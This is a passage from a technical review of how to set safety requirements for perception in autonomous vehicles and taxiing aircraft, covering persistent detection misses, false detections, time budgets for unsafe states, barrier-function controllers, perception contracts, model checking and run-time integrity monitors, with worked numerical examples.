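### How long misses last

Many misses last longer than a moment but are not permanent. For example, a network may lose a cyclist for half a second because of glare or a lamp post. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) represents such misses with a two-state Markov chain, in which the object is either detected or missed and the next state depends only on the present one. Its two parameters are the overall share of time in which the object is missed and the average duration of a miss. The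 simulations varied the average duration up to ten seconds.

In such a chain, the probability of missing all 22 images is

share missed × (1 − 1/L)²¹

where L is the average number of images in an unbroken run of misses. Every network in the table below misses 10% of images.

| Average run of misses | Encounters missed throughout | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 images (independent misses) | 10⁻²² | Far below |
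| 2 images | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 42 times below |
| 2.5 images | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | Slightly above |
| 3 images | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 times above |
| 10 images (1 s) | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 5,500 times above |

If the average run lengthens from two images to three, the network goes from well within the limit to ten times over it, even though its miss rate per image stays the same.

Few measurements exist of how many consecutive frames a miss lasts. *MTBF Model for AVs* found three severe misses in lidar recordings taken at 5 frames a second. They lasted 17 frames in total, an average of nearly six frames or about 1.1 seconds each. The network detected around 90% of objects, so misses would have averaged 1.1 frames if they were independent from frame to frame. Three events are too few for a reliable average, but they fit the expectation that misses persist.

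Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a car that the detector missed for three time steps in a row, probably because it was far away and its black surfaces absorbed the laser light. A tracker is a program that links detections over time and keeps a record of objects between them. If a tracker treats misses as independent, with a 5% miss rate, three misses in a row reduce the estimated probability that the car exists from 99.9% to 11%. If the tracker allows for persistent misses, the probability is still 87.5%.

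In their tests, this correction raised a standard tracking score only slightly, from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a simpler one. But the score counts errors over all time steps, so a rare miss would barely change it, even if the miss lasted long enough to cause a collision.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *TRIM*. They trained a monitor to recognise when a lidar detector was missing something. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the monitor scored 0.692 for misses in the current frame and 0.687 for misses 1.5 seconds ahead. They note that the second score may be partly due to errors that persist from the current frame.

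Limiting how long a miss lasts is therefore more useful than only limiting how often misses occur. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses such a limit for a car that approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker drops the stopped vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and a physical calculation shows that five more lead to a crash. *The missing link* (2021) generalises the idea by basing the safety argument on patterns of errors during a drive instead of single errors.

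The tolerable length of a miss also depends on what the vehicle does when the object reappears. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated motorway traffic in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. The same delay at the shuttle's last braking point would mean an impact at 25 km/h. The shuttle's tracker should therefore keep an object in memory for longer than the longest run of misses that testers expect, although this cannot help a person whom the network has never detected.

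### A sign detector for taxiing aircraft

Pai carries out the whole conversion for the camera system that warns pilots of No Entry signs. The 12 images in which the network must find a sign follow from a stopping distance, as they do for the shuttle. The system has to see the sign from 85 m away. At the maximum taxiing speed of 15.4 m/s, the aircraft travels 46 m during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 m while braking at 6 m/s². The remaining 19 m take 1.2 seconds, enough for 12 images at about ten a second.

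Pai's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs is a limit per sign, because he divided the limit per flight by the number of signs, though he labels it "per flight" in one place and "per taxi operation" in another. It is a hundred times looser than the shuttle's limit per encounter. The pilots are also looking for the signs, so the system is only a backup, and the analysis classes its failure as minor.

Since the software needs 6 detections in the 12 images to confirm a sign, it fails if the network misses 7 or more. If the misses are independent and each has probability p, the binomial formula gives the probability of this:

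P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, and the formula then gives 5 × 10⁻⁵ missed signs, a quarter of the limit.

The confirmation threshold is a design choice. According to Pai's graph, requiring seven detections would lower the permitted miss rate to roughly 0.09, and five would raise it to roughly 0.18. An earlier analysis of the same aircraft system used a less precise formula and settled on five detections and a miss rate of 0.19. By Pai's formula, a system with those values would miss about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, twice his limit.

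Lowering the threshold always makes this requirement easier to meet, and the calculation allows a designer to lower it to one. A limit on false alarms would counteract this, but Pai leaves that for later work and acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic without it.

He also derives a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 per window from the average number of misses plus one standard deviation, (1.2 + 1.04) / 12. This ratio is awkward as a strict limit because three misses in 12 images exceed it, and a network with independent misses at exactly the required rate of 0.1 would have three or more in about one window in nine. The software would still confirm the sign in nearly all of those windows. The ratio is more useful as an early warning that performance may be declining.

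Pai calculates that the test needs at least 26,393 images. With that many, the probability that the estimate is off by more than 0.012, half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, is at most one in 1,000. The images have to be independent, so 12 views of one sign may count as little more than one image. Even a test of this size checks only the limit per image, not the limit of one missed sign in 5,000.

Pai defends the independence assumption by arguing that a network that fails at random falls between a perfect network and one that always fails, so the derived requirements are a tolerable worst case. But at the same miss rate per image, long runs of misses are worse than randomly scattered ones, so his check on real image sequences is still needed.

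### Errors that change what the vehicle does

A detector can also cause a collision by reporting a real pedestrian in the wrong place. *MTBF Model for AVs* counts a perception error as relevant to safety only if it changes the decision of the planning software, by preventing a necessary emergency manoeuvre or causing an unnecessary one. For the distance to a vehicle ahead, an error of the first kind satisfies

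reported distance > required safe distance > true distance

The same rule covers a missed object if its reported distance is treated as infinite. The shuttle's required distance to someone standing in its path is 17.5 m. If the person is 17 m away and the detector reports 19 m, the shuttle carries on when it should brake. A 4 m error for someone 30 m away is twice as large but does not yet affect whether the shuttle brakes.

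Designers can allow for distance errors by making the shuttle brake earlier. If it brakes as soon as the reported distance falls below 20 m, it can tolerate an overestimate of up to 2.5 m. A larger overestimate in every image up to the last braking point would count as a miss, under the same limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Vaicenavicius and colleagues define failure in this way, so their model needs no separate limit for distance errors.

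Errors in speed matter most when the shuttle has to predict where someone will be. In the 4 seconds the shuttle takes to travel 40 m, an error of 0.5 m/s in a pedestrian's walking speed shifts the predicted position by 2 m, the full width of the shuttle. Over 17.5 m, the same error shifts it by 0.9 m. Errors in an object's class often matter less. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian may have no consequence if the vehicle brakes, although confusing the two could also lead the vehicle to predict their movements wrongly.

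Many errors involve objects the vehicle could never reach, so developers define a relevance zone and count only the misses inside it. Yatbaz and colleagues use a corridor extending 50 m ahead of the vehicle and 5.5 m to each side. In this corridor, CenterPoint, a widely used lidar network, missed at least one road user in 15.25% of 6,019 test frames, although such networks score well on standard benchmarks. The count includes distant and partly hidden objects, and objects missed in only a single frame, so it is not a rate of dangerous failures.

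For the shuttle, the corridor would need a different shape, one that widens with distance. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s can cover 2.5 m while the shuttle travels 17.5 m, and 5.6 m while it travels 40 m. With half the shuttle's width added, the corridor has to reach 3.5 m from the centre line at 17.5 m and 6.6 m at 40 m. For a child running at 4 m/s, it has to reach 8 m even at 17.5 m. Yatbaz and colleagues also accept a detection up to 3 m from the true position. If the shuttle reacted 3 m late because of such an error, it would hit the person at 18 km/h.

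Simulation can replace these hand-drawn zones. In *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Singh, Hari and colleagues propose adding errors to the world model at every step of a simulated drive and recording which sequences of errors still end safely. The boundary between safe and unsafe sequences gives limits on localisation error and separate detection ranges for the front, sides and rear of the vehicle. The number of possible sequences is enormous, so they suggest simulating only physically plausible errors and the objects most likely to collide with the vehicle. They give no numerical limits, and any limits found this way would apply only to the planning software used in the simulation.

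### What average precision leaves out

Developers usually compare detectors by *average precision*. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Lowering the confidence required to report an object raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number, and mean average precision averages that number over classes such as cars and pedestrians.

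Piazzoni and colleagues point out that such scores don't account for how long a miss lasts, how sensitive the vehicle's decisions are to errors in position, or which objects matter. Recall falls by the same amount whether the system misses an object in one image in each of ten encounters or misses the same child in ten consecutive images. A parked car on the far side of the road can count as much as a cyclist directly ahead.

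The scoring of positions can be even more misleading. Benchmarks divide the area where the reported and true boxes around an object overlap by the total area the two boxes cover. Piazzoni and colleagues cite a benchmark that requires a ratio of at least 0.7 for a car and 0.5 for a pedestrian. Seen from above, a 4.8 m long box around a car can be 0.8 m too far forward and still pass. But the benchmark counts a pedestrian as missed if the 0.6 m square box around them is 0.25 m out of place, even though the shuttle would brake correctly in response to it.

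Even a metric designed for safety depends on choices that testers need to write down. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) lists such choices, including whether to ignore a single missed frame and how to treat computing time. Some tests timestamp each detection with the time the sensor recorded the data, which omits the delay before the planner receives the detection. If processing takes 0.2 seconds, the shuttle travels 2 m before the detection is available, so its testers should record when each detection becomes available.

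Another approach, which Pai attributes to Hu and colleagues, derives requirements from image changes that do not impair human vision. If people can still recognise a pedestrian in light fog, the network should as well. This gives developers a reasoned list of conditions to test, but as Singh and colleagues observe, the method does not start from the safety requirements of the whole system. The shuttle's developers cannot use it to decide whether one miss in 500,000 encounters is good enough, and people also overlook pedestrians whom a vehicle ought to detect.

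### False detections and needless braking

The limit on misses needs a companion limit on false detections, because a detector that reported a pedestrian in every image would never miss one, but the shuttle would never move. Published numbers for this second limit are hard to find. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that needless braking can injure passengers or cause a collision with a following vehicle. Their model assumes it is never dangerous, and they suggest modelling the distance and reactions of the traffic behind.

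*MTBF Model for AVs* estimates that if a false alarm on a motorway causes braking at 8 m/s² for one second at 130 km/h, a severe collision follows only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 m away. Singh and colleagues suggest that high recall alone may suffice in a pedestrian zone, whereas a motorway also demands high precision. Relying on recall alone in a pedestrian zone is reasonable for a slow car with belted occupants, but less so for a shuttle whose passengers may be standing.

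The operator can derive the shuttle's limit on needless hard stops from the half of the harm budget reserved for everything other than localisation and detection. Suppose it allots 10⁻⁸ serious injuries per hour to these stops, and one stop in 10,000 seriously injures someone. The shuttle may then make 10⁻⁸ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁴ needless hard stops per hour, or one every 10,000 hours. A fleet of a thousand shuttles could make about 400 a year, or about 40 if one stop in 1,000 caused a serious injury.

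If the vehicle brakes after a single detection, the limit at 36,000 images an hour is 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ false detections per image. Waiting for three detections within 22 images raises this limit to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ and lowers the permitted miss rate for a pedestrian visible from 40 m from 55% to 42%. This large gain for a small reduction assumes that false detections and misses are each independent from image to image.

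False detections also persist. Motro and Ghosh show a detector reporting a nonexistent vehicle at the roadside for several time steps, apparently because a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together resembled one. If the shuttle passed a similar group of objects three times an hour and made a hard stop each time, its rate of false stops would be 30,000 times the limit. Test drives would soon reveal the problem, though, because the route is fixed.

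The shuttle can also reduce the harm by braking gently at first. At 2 m/s² it needs 30 m to stop, so when it detects something further away, it can begin with half its normal deceleration and brake harder only if later images confirm the object. Most false detections would then cause a brief slowdown instead of a fall.

Trackers can filter out some of the remaining false objects. Motro and Ghosh's tracker stores suspicious objects and labels them as probably false, which raised the tracking score from 81.4 to 86.6 with the strong detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 with the simpler one. These gains are much larger than those they got from modelling persistent misses. But they assumed that false objects are unlikely to move. That works for vehicles in traffic, but in a town centre it could cause the tracker to filter out a pedestrian who is standing still. If the filter removes a real person, testers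 should count that as a miss, under the same limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter.

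## Setting limits on time spent in an unsafe state

The shuttle steers by its position estimate ten times a second, so the effect of an error depends on the errors before it and the corrections after it. If localisation places the shuttle a constant 0.10 m too far left, the controller steers right and the shuttle settles 0.10 m to the right of its path, where it can safely stay all day. If the error instead grows by 0.03 m with each update, it reaches 0.30 m after ten updates, which is beyond the 0.28 m alert limit.

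The tolerable error also changes along the route. Singh and colleagues note that localisation should be more accurate at a busy junction than on an empty rural road. Many errors end before they do harm. In the intersection model by Popov and colleagues, an overlooked hazard goes unnoticed for an average of 0.8 s in fast driving between junctions and 2.9 s in slow driving at junctions. Some hazards disappear without any response, for example when the car ahead brakes and then speeds up again.

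### What counts as unsafe

A vehicle is in an unsafe state when one ordinary event, or just the passage of time, would lead to harm, but published definitions often count a state as unsafe only after that point. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, call a lane-keeping vehicle unsafe once its centre is half a lane width from the middle of the lane, when half of the shuttle would already be over the line.

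In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) require a taxiing aircraft to stay within 8 m of the centre line, beyond which it would leave the taxiway, and to point no more than 35° away from the line. The heading limit is closer to the definition above, because an aircraft at that angle may still be on the taxiway but is hard to bring back on course.

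Heading and offset need to be judged together. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), a lane-keeping study with a simulated electric vehicle, includes a measure that combines them:

tracking error = |ψ + arctan(K × d / v)|

Here ψ is the heading error, d the sideways offset, v the speed and K a constant that sets how quickly the vehicle returns to its path. With K = 1 per second, a shuttle travelling at 10 m/s and 0.2 m left of its path scores zero if it points 1.1° to the right, because it is already heading back. If it points 1.1° to the left, it scores 2.3°.

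The shuttle is in an unsafe state when its position estimate is drifting from the true position and the system has raised no alarm. The error is still within the alert limit, but even without a further fault it will grow past that limit and start an excursion.

For an indoor robot, an unsafe state more often leads to harm only when a further event occurs. A warehouse robot that travels at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 1.5 m/s² (illustrative figures) needs 1.2 m to stop, so it is in an unsafe state whenever it has not confirmed that the next 1.2 m of floor is clear. It could drive in that state for minutes without harming anyone, provided nobody stepped out from between the shelves.

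### Why a percentage of time is a poor budget

For rare unsafe states, the share of time follows from how often they begin and how long they last:

share of time ≈ entry rate × mean duration

A share of 0.1% is 3.6 s in an hour. If the shuttle's estimate drifts sideways at 0.3 m/s, which corresponds to a heading error of 1.7° at full speed, the error reaches the alert limit in 0.28 / 0.3 = 0.93 s.

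| Drifts per hour | Duration of each | Share of time | Error at the end of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 s | 0.1% | 1.08 m |
| 4 | 0.9 s | 0.1% | 0.27 m |
| 36 | 0.1 s | 0.1% | 0.03 m |

All three rows have the same share, but only the first contains an excursion. A percentage works better for the warehouse robot. If people step out in front of it twice an hour and it is blind 0.1% of the time, it meets someone while blind 0.002 times an hour on average, however the blind time is divided, provided that the blind spells are unrelated to the presence of people.

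A limit on the mean duration is not enough for the shuttle either, so the budget needs a maximum duration too. If drift durations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 s, one drift in 11,000 lasts longer than 0.93 s. At 36 drifts an hour, that is an excursion about every 310 hours, which is about 3,200 times the permitted rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.

The requirement also needs a maximum rate of entry into the unsafe state, because short drifts can add up. Suppose the estimate takes 5 s to recover after a drift, and drifts begin independently and are equally likely to go left or right. If each drift lasts 0.5 s, it adds 0.15 m of error, and two in the same direction within 5 s exceed the limit. With λ drifts per hour, this happens λ² × (5 / 3600) / 2 times an hour. If each drift lasts only 0.4 s, it takes three in a row in the same direction to exceed the limit.

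| Longest drift | Drifts needed for an excursion | Permitted drifts per hour | Permitted unsafe time per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 2 | 0.038 | 0.02 s |
| 0.4 s | 3 | 1.3 | 0.5 s |

Shortening the longest drift by a tenth of a second allows about 27 times as much time in the unsafe state for the same excursion rate. The shuttle is therefore limited to one drift per hour, lasting at most 0.4 s. Runs of three drifts account for about half of the 10⁻⁶ excursions allowed per hour. The other half allows one drift in two million to last longer than 0.4 s. For simplicity, these limits leave no allowance for other causes of excursions. The hourly limit would have to be lower if drifts came in clusters, for example on one badly mapped street, or if an attacker timed them.

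Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, arrive at a duration limit through control theory. They model misses as a two-state Markov chain, as Piazzoni and colleagues do, with an entry rate and an exit rate for the missed state, and give a condition under which the average squared tracking error stays bounded. In the simplest case, the error shrinks at rate a while the target is visible and grows at rate b while it isn't, and their condition reduces to

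exit rate > 2b + (b / a) × entry rate

If b is 0.5 per second, the average miss must be shorter than one second, however rare misses are, because random durations include a few very long ones during which the error grows exponentially. The condition applies to linear models of driving, and a bounded average error does not rule out a single large error.

### Controllers with a margin for measurement error

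A *control barrier function*, h, measures how much room a vehicle has left. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge. The controller may use up this room only gradually:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α sets how quickly the vehicle may approach the edge. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin for errors in the estimated state. In a simplified shuttle whose controller sets the sideways speed u directly, the room left is the 0.50 m clearance minus the offset, and their condition becomes

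u ≤ α × (0.50 − reported offset − ε)

where ε is the largest possible error in the reported offset. With α = 1 per second and a reported offset of 0.40 m, a shuttle with perfect perception could still move outwards at 0.10 m/s. If ε is 0.06 m, the limit drops to 0.04 m/s. If ε is 0.15 m, the shuttle has to move back towards the middle at 0.05 m/s or faster.

Developers can also use the method in reverse to find the tolerable error in each state. By Dean and colleagues' theorem, a safe action exists as long as the error stays below a bound that depends on the state. The bound is large where steering strongly affects h, or where the vehicle would stay safe without steering. Perception needs to be most accurate near the edge of the safe set where steering has little effect on h, so developers should collect more training data there.

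Dean and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled platform. A model trained on 800 labelled images estimated its position and tilt from a camera. The Segway left its safe region with an ordinary barrier function, but stayed inside when the function included a margin for an assumed error bound of ε = 0.2. The largest error in the second run was 0.201, slightly above that bound.

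The guarantee depends on that bound holding in every state, and Dean and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning research usually studies average errors instead. They also assume that each image corresponds to only one state, which is false when streets look alike.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) derives error bounds from data with conformal prediction, which takes a high percentile of the errors in a calibration set as the bound for new errors. Since perception errors vary with the vehicle's state, it divides the states into regions and gives each its own bound, which is less conservative than using one bound for all of them. But if a bound covers 99% of updates, errors on the shuttle would still exceed it 360 times an hour.

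### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* lists the outputs that perception may deliver for each true state. Miao and colleagues give two conditions for a valid contract. *Conformance* means the network's real outputs are always on the list, in every environment considered. *Correctness* means the vehicle stays in its safe region whichever of the listed outputs the controller receives.

Suppose the shuttle is 0.40 m right of the middle. It stays safe if perception reports any offset between 0.20 m and 0.70 m to the right, because the controller then steers left. A report of 0.10 m to the left would make it steer further right, so the contract excludes it. The contract therefore allows an error of 0.30 m to the right but only 0.20 m to the left (illustrative figures), which a single limit in metres cannot express.

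The true state is unknown while the vehicle is driving, so Miao and colleagues use the contract to estimate which true states could have produced each perception output. The controller then acts on the most dangerous of them. They tested this on simulated cars that used the YOLO and LaneNet networks to follow a lane and keep their distance in varied weather. The correction kept the cars safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios in which the original system became unsafe. In the corrected scenarios, the cars took only 2.8% longer on average.

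Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 failed because the contract did not match the network's behaviour. They used a second neural network to learn which states could have produced each output, and this second network can also be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Developers can prove correctness mathematically, but for a camera and a neural network they can only test on data whether they conform to the contract.

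In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) analysed an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through a series of gates. Their method identifies the conditions under which each is safe. When a safety proof fails, the method can still find conditions that may break safety, such as a low sun, which an operator could exclude from the operational design domain.

### Model checking with a measured error table

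*Probabilistic model checking* calculates the probability that a system described by states and transition probabilities will ever reach an unsafe state. Păsăreanu and colleagues applied it to TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. The network estimates the aircraft's offset and heading from a camera image. Modelling the camera and the network in detail would be impractical, so the researchers replaced both with a table of how often the network confuses one state with another. They measured it on 11,108 images, with five ranges of offset and three of heading. These are the results for heading:

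| True heading | Reported as straight | Reported as left | Reported as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Under their controller rules, an aircraft on the centre line and heading straight has a 26.6% probability of being turned right unnecessarily, mostly because the network wrongly outputs a left heading. The turn leaves the aircraft right of the line and pointing right. The probability that the controller then turns it right again is 3.7%, and in the model this second turn takes the heading past the 35° limit. The probability of an unsafe heading after only two decisions is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%.

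Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that rejects images the network is likely to get wrong. About 82% of images passed, and on those heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76%. With the new error table, the probability of the same failure falls to about 0.4%. The system reads the camera again after rejecting an image, but the model keeps the aircraft still in the meantime. A real aircraft would keep rolling, so developers would have to count that time towards the duration limit.

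The calculation treats each misreading as independent of the one before. If whatever caused the first wrong turn always caused the second, the probability would be 27% instead of 1%. The researchers also assume that the images represent the conditions in service. They calculated confidence intervals only for models with up to four steps, and they left out confusions that never appeared in the data. The zero in the table comes from 2,101 images, so the true rate could be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence.

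*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) describes a *shield*, a filter between the controller and the vehicle, that accounts for this uncertainty. The method puts a confidence interval around every entry in the error table and calculates the range of probabilities for each possible true state. The shield then allows an action only if it is safe with at least a chosen probability throughout that range. Suppose a right turn is safe unless the aircraft already points right, and the probability that it does is between 4% and 12%. A shield that requires a 95% probability of safety would block the turn, because the probability could be as low as 88%.

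Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways measured error rates can become misleading. A new controller may bring the aircraft into different states, which changes the overall error rate but not the rates within each state, so their table remains valid. New weather or a new airport can change the rates within each state, and the intervals then help only if they include the new rates. The shield was safer than existing methods across four test problems, including TaxiNet, but the version with a proven guarantee was too slow for the largest models.

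A shield can also leave no permitted action. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), another study of a taxiing aircraft, shows that this can happen even with perfect perception. The shuttle would need a prepared response for this situation, such as a controlled stop.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

*Risk-driven design* starts during training. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, calculate the future cost of making error ε in state s, called the risk ρ(s, ε), and add it to the quantity the network learns to minimise:

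training loss = ordinary error + λ × ρ(s, ε)

Here λ sets the weight of the risk term. In the first example, a controller has to keep a pendulum upright using camera images. If the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians and the network estimates 0.4, the controller still pushes it the right way. If the network estimates 0, the controller does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling. Ordinary training penalises the two errors equally. Adding the risk term raised the average time the pendulum stayed upright from 234 to 492 steps, out of a possible 500.

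Corso and colleagues' second example was a camera system that detects other aircraft so that its own aircraft can avoid them. They simulated 1,000 encounters that would all have ended in a near collision without avoidance. Training with both the risk term and extra images of high-risk situations reduced near collisions by 37% compared with ordinary training, while adding the extra images alone reduced them by 33%. The extra images mainly showed encounters with just enough time left to avoid a collision, since detection makes no difference once a collision is inevitable.

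Corso and colleagues state that the method gives no safety guarantee, so developers still need separate limits and tests. The method also assumes that each error depends only on the current state, which excludes systems that combine several images over time, such as the shuttle's tracker. Their aircraft example leaves out the risk from false detections, which the shuttle's developers have to limit separately.

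### When one network drives

Some driving systems use a single network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking commands. Such a network need not output a position or a list of objects. Without those outputs, developers cannot measure its localisation error or per-image miss rate, and they have no error table for a model checker.

They can still set a limit per encounter. Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate the expected number of collisions by multiplying the number of obstacles by the probability of hitting each one. In their example, the target is one collision per 100,000 km and the vehicle meets one obstacle per 100 km, so it may hit one obstacle in 1,000. The calculation works with or without a separate detector. For the shuttle, the limit would apply to people it fails to brake for instead of people it fails to detect, and it would have to include planning errors,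 because nobody could separate them from detection errors.

Developers can also still set limits on unsafe states if they define those states by the vehicle's actual motion. For example, the shuttle could count as unsafe whenever its current course would take it out of its lane within a second. Testers can use an accurate onboard reference system to measure how often this happens and how long it lasts.

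A contract can apply to the commands instead of the perception outputs. For each true state, it would list the steering and braking commands that keep the vehicle in its safe region. Testers can check the vehicle's commands against this list in a simulator, where they know the true state. Enforcing the contract on the road would require a separate estimate of that state, with its own limits on localisation error and missed obstacles.

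With a single network, developers mainly lose the ability to test parts separately. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that developers who rely on road tests of the complete vehicle must repeat them from scratch after changing almost any module. Retraining a single network could require the same repetition every time.

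## Setting requirements for run-time monitors

A run-time monitor checks the output of perception while the vehicle is driving and raises an alarm when that output seems unreliable. It allows a network to fail more often than the harm budget would otherwise permit, because only the failures that the monitor misses stay undetected:

undetected failures per hour = raw failures per hour × miss probability of the monitor

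Suppose the shuttle's localisation error exceeds its alert limit 10⁻² times an hour, or once in 100 hours. Undetected excursions are limited to 10⁻⁶ per hour, so the monitor may miss 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴ of these failures, or one in 10,000. If short drifts that add up use half of the excursion limit, as in the budget for unsafe time, the monitor may miss only one in 20,000. A similar calculation applies to obstacles. A monitor that caught nine in ten overlooked pedestrians in time would raise the permitted miss probability from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter.

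### What counts as a miss

The miss probability is an average over the failures that occur in service. Suppose 99% of the localiser's failures are sudden jumps, which the monitor always detects, and 1% are slow drifts from a dirty lens, which it never detects. The monitor would miss one failure in 100, which is 100 times the tolerable rate, but developers who tested it only on jumps would find no misses.

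An alarm that comes too late also counts as a missed detection. Under the budget for unsafe time, the monitor has 0.4 s, or four updates, to detect a drift. In that time, an error growing at 0.3 m/s reaches 0.12 m, and the shuttle needs part of the remaining margin to stop. A match to the wrong street pushes the error past the limit in a single update, so the monitor has to reject the match before the steering uses it.

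The monitor itself can break down. If it fails silently once in 10,000 hours and the operator tests it every 12 hours, each failure goes unnoticed for 6 hours on average. The monitor is then out of action for 6 × 10⁻⁴ of the time, which is six times the permitted miss probability. An automatic test every hour would reduce the time out of action to 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the total.

### Computing a protection level

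For normally distributed errors, the protection level is K × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the position error and K depends on the permitted risk. Satellite receivers also have to allow for faulty measurements, such as a signal that has bounced off a building, and they do so with a consistency check called *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (RAIM).

In one version, the receiver leaves out each measurement in turn, recalculates its position and compares the result with the position from all measurements. If the two differ by more than a threshold T, it raises an alarm. If they don't, the protection level for a fault in the omitted measurement is

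T + K′ × σ(rest)

where σ(rest) is the standard deviation of the position calculated without that measurement. The formula adds two distances. The reported position is at most T from the recalculated one, which in turn is at most K′ × σ(rest) from the truth, at the chosen probability.

In an example with illustrative figures throughout, the shuttle measures its sideways position from each of three landmarks. Each measurement has a σ of 5 cm and is faulty in one sample out of 100,000. T allows one false alarm per million comparisons. The permitted risk of 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ per sample is split equally between normal errors and faults.

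| | Three landmarks | Two landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal errors, K × σ | 6.06 × 2.89 = 17.5 cm | 6.06 × 3.54 = 21.4 cm |
| One fault, T + K′ × σ(rest) | 10.0 + 4.07 × 3.54 = 24.4 cm | 17.3 + 3.98 × 5.00 = 37.2 cm |
| Protection level (the larger) | 0.24 m | 0.37 m |
| Result with an alert limit of 0.28 m | Keep driving | Alarm |

When a parked truck hides one landmark, the shuttle has to raise an alarm even if its position estimate is accurate, because the two remaining landmarks are not enough to rule out a dangerous fault.

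The calculation is valid only if σ bounds the normal errors and no more than one measurement is faulty at a time. If faults are independent, two occur together in about three samples out of ten billion, which is roughly a tenth of the permitted risk. A dirty lens that shifts all three measurements would violate the independence assumption.

### Consistency checks for cameras

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts RAIM to a network that finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image and predicts a standard deviation for each coordinate. The standard deviation alone is not a sufficient monitor, because a network can predict a small one for a badly wrong coordinate when the image is unfamiliar.

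The check has four steps:

1. Calculate the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners, giving less weight to uncertain ones.
2. Project the known runway corners back into the image from that position.
3. Divide the remaining differences by their predicted standard deviations, square them and add them up, with a correction for the fit in the first step.
4. Reject the whole set of corners if the sum exceeds a threshold.

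Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom for the check. If the errors are Gaussian and independent, with the predicted spread, the sum of squared normalised residuals follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The threshold for a false-alarm probability p is then −2 ln p, or 27.6 for one in a million.

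The network once placed the far end of a runway 184 m too close. Valentin and colleagues simulated this error across their validation images, and the resulting sums were clearly separate from the normal ones. They don't report detection or false-alarm rates, and smaller errors would be harder to separate.

The false-alarm rate is very sensitive to the predicted spread. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing the predicted standard deviations by about 20% before using the system where safety depends on it. Without that correction, a threshold set for one false alarm in a million would give about one in 15,000. Overestimating the spread reduces false alarms but makes the check less sensitive to faults.

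The check also becomes weaker as the errors in different corners become more correlated. If they are perfectly correlated, all the corners can fit a wrong position and the check won't detect the error. This could happen to the shuttle if two streets had identical façades, because the landmarks would be consistent with one another even though they were all matched to the wrong street.

### Networks that verify place matches

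Visual place recognition usually returns one best match, so it has no set of landmarks to compare. *Improving Visual Place Recognition Based Robot Navigation By Verifying Localization Estimates* adds a second, small network that accepts or rejects each match. Its input is 192 statistics about the current image, the matched image, the difference between them and the distances to all stored images. The researchers trained it on matches whose true error they knew, with a tolerance of 0.5 m indoors and 1 m outdoors. The training penalty for accepting a wrong match was between 3 and 35 times the penalty for rejecting a right one.

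In one experiment, a wheeled robot had to stop within 0.5 m of a goal. Verification raised its success rate from about 41% to 55% and cut the average error from 9.8 m to 3.1 m. The largest errors remained around 50 m.

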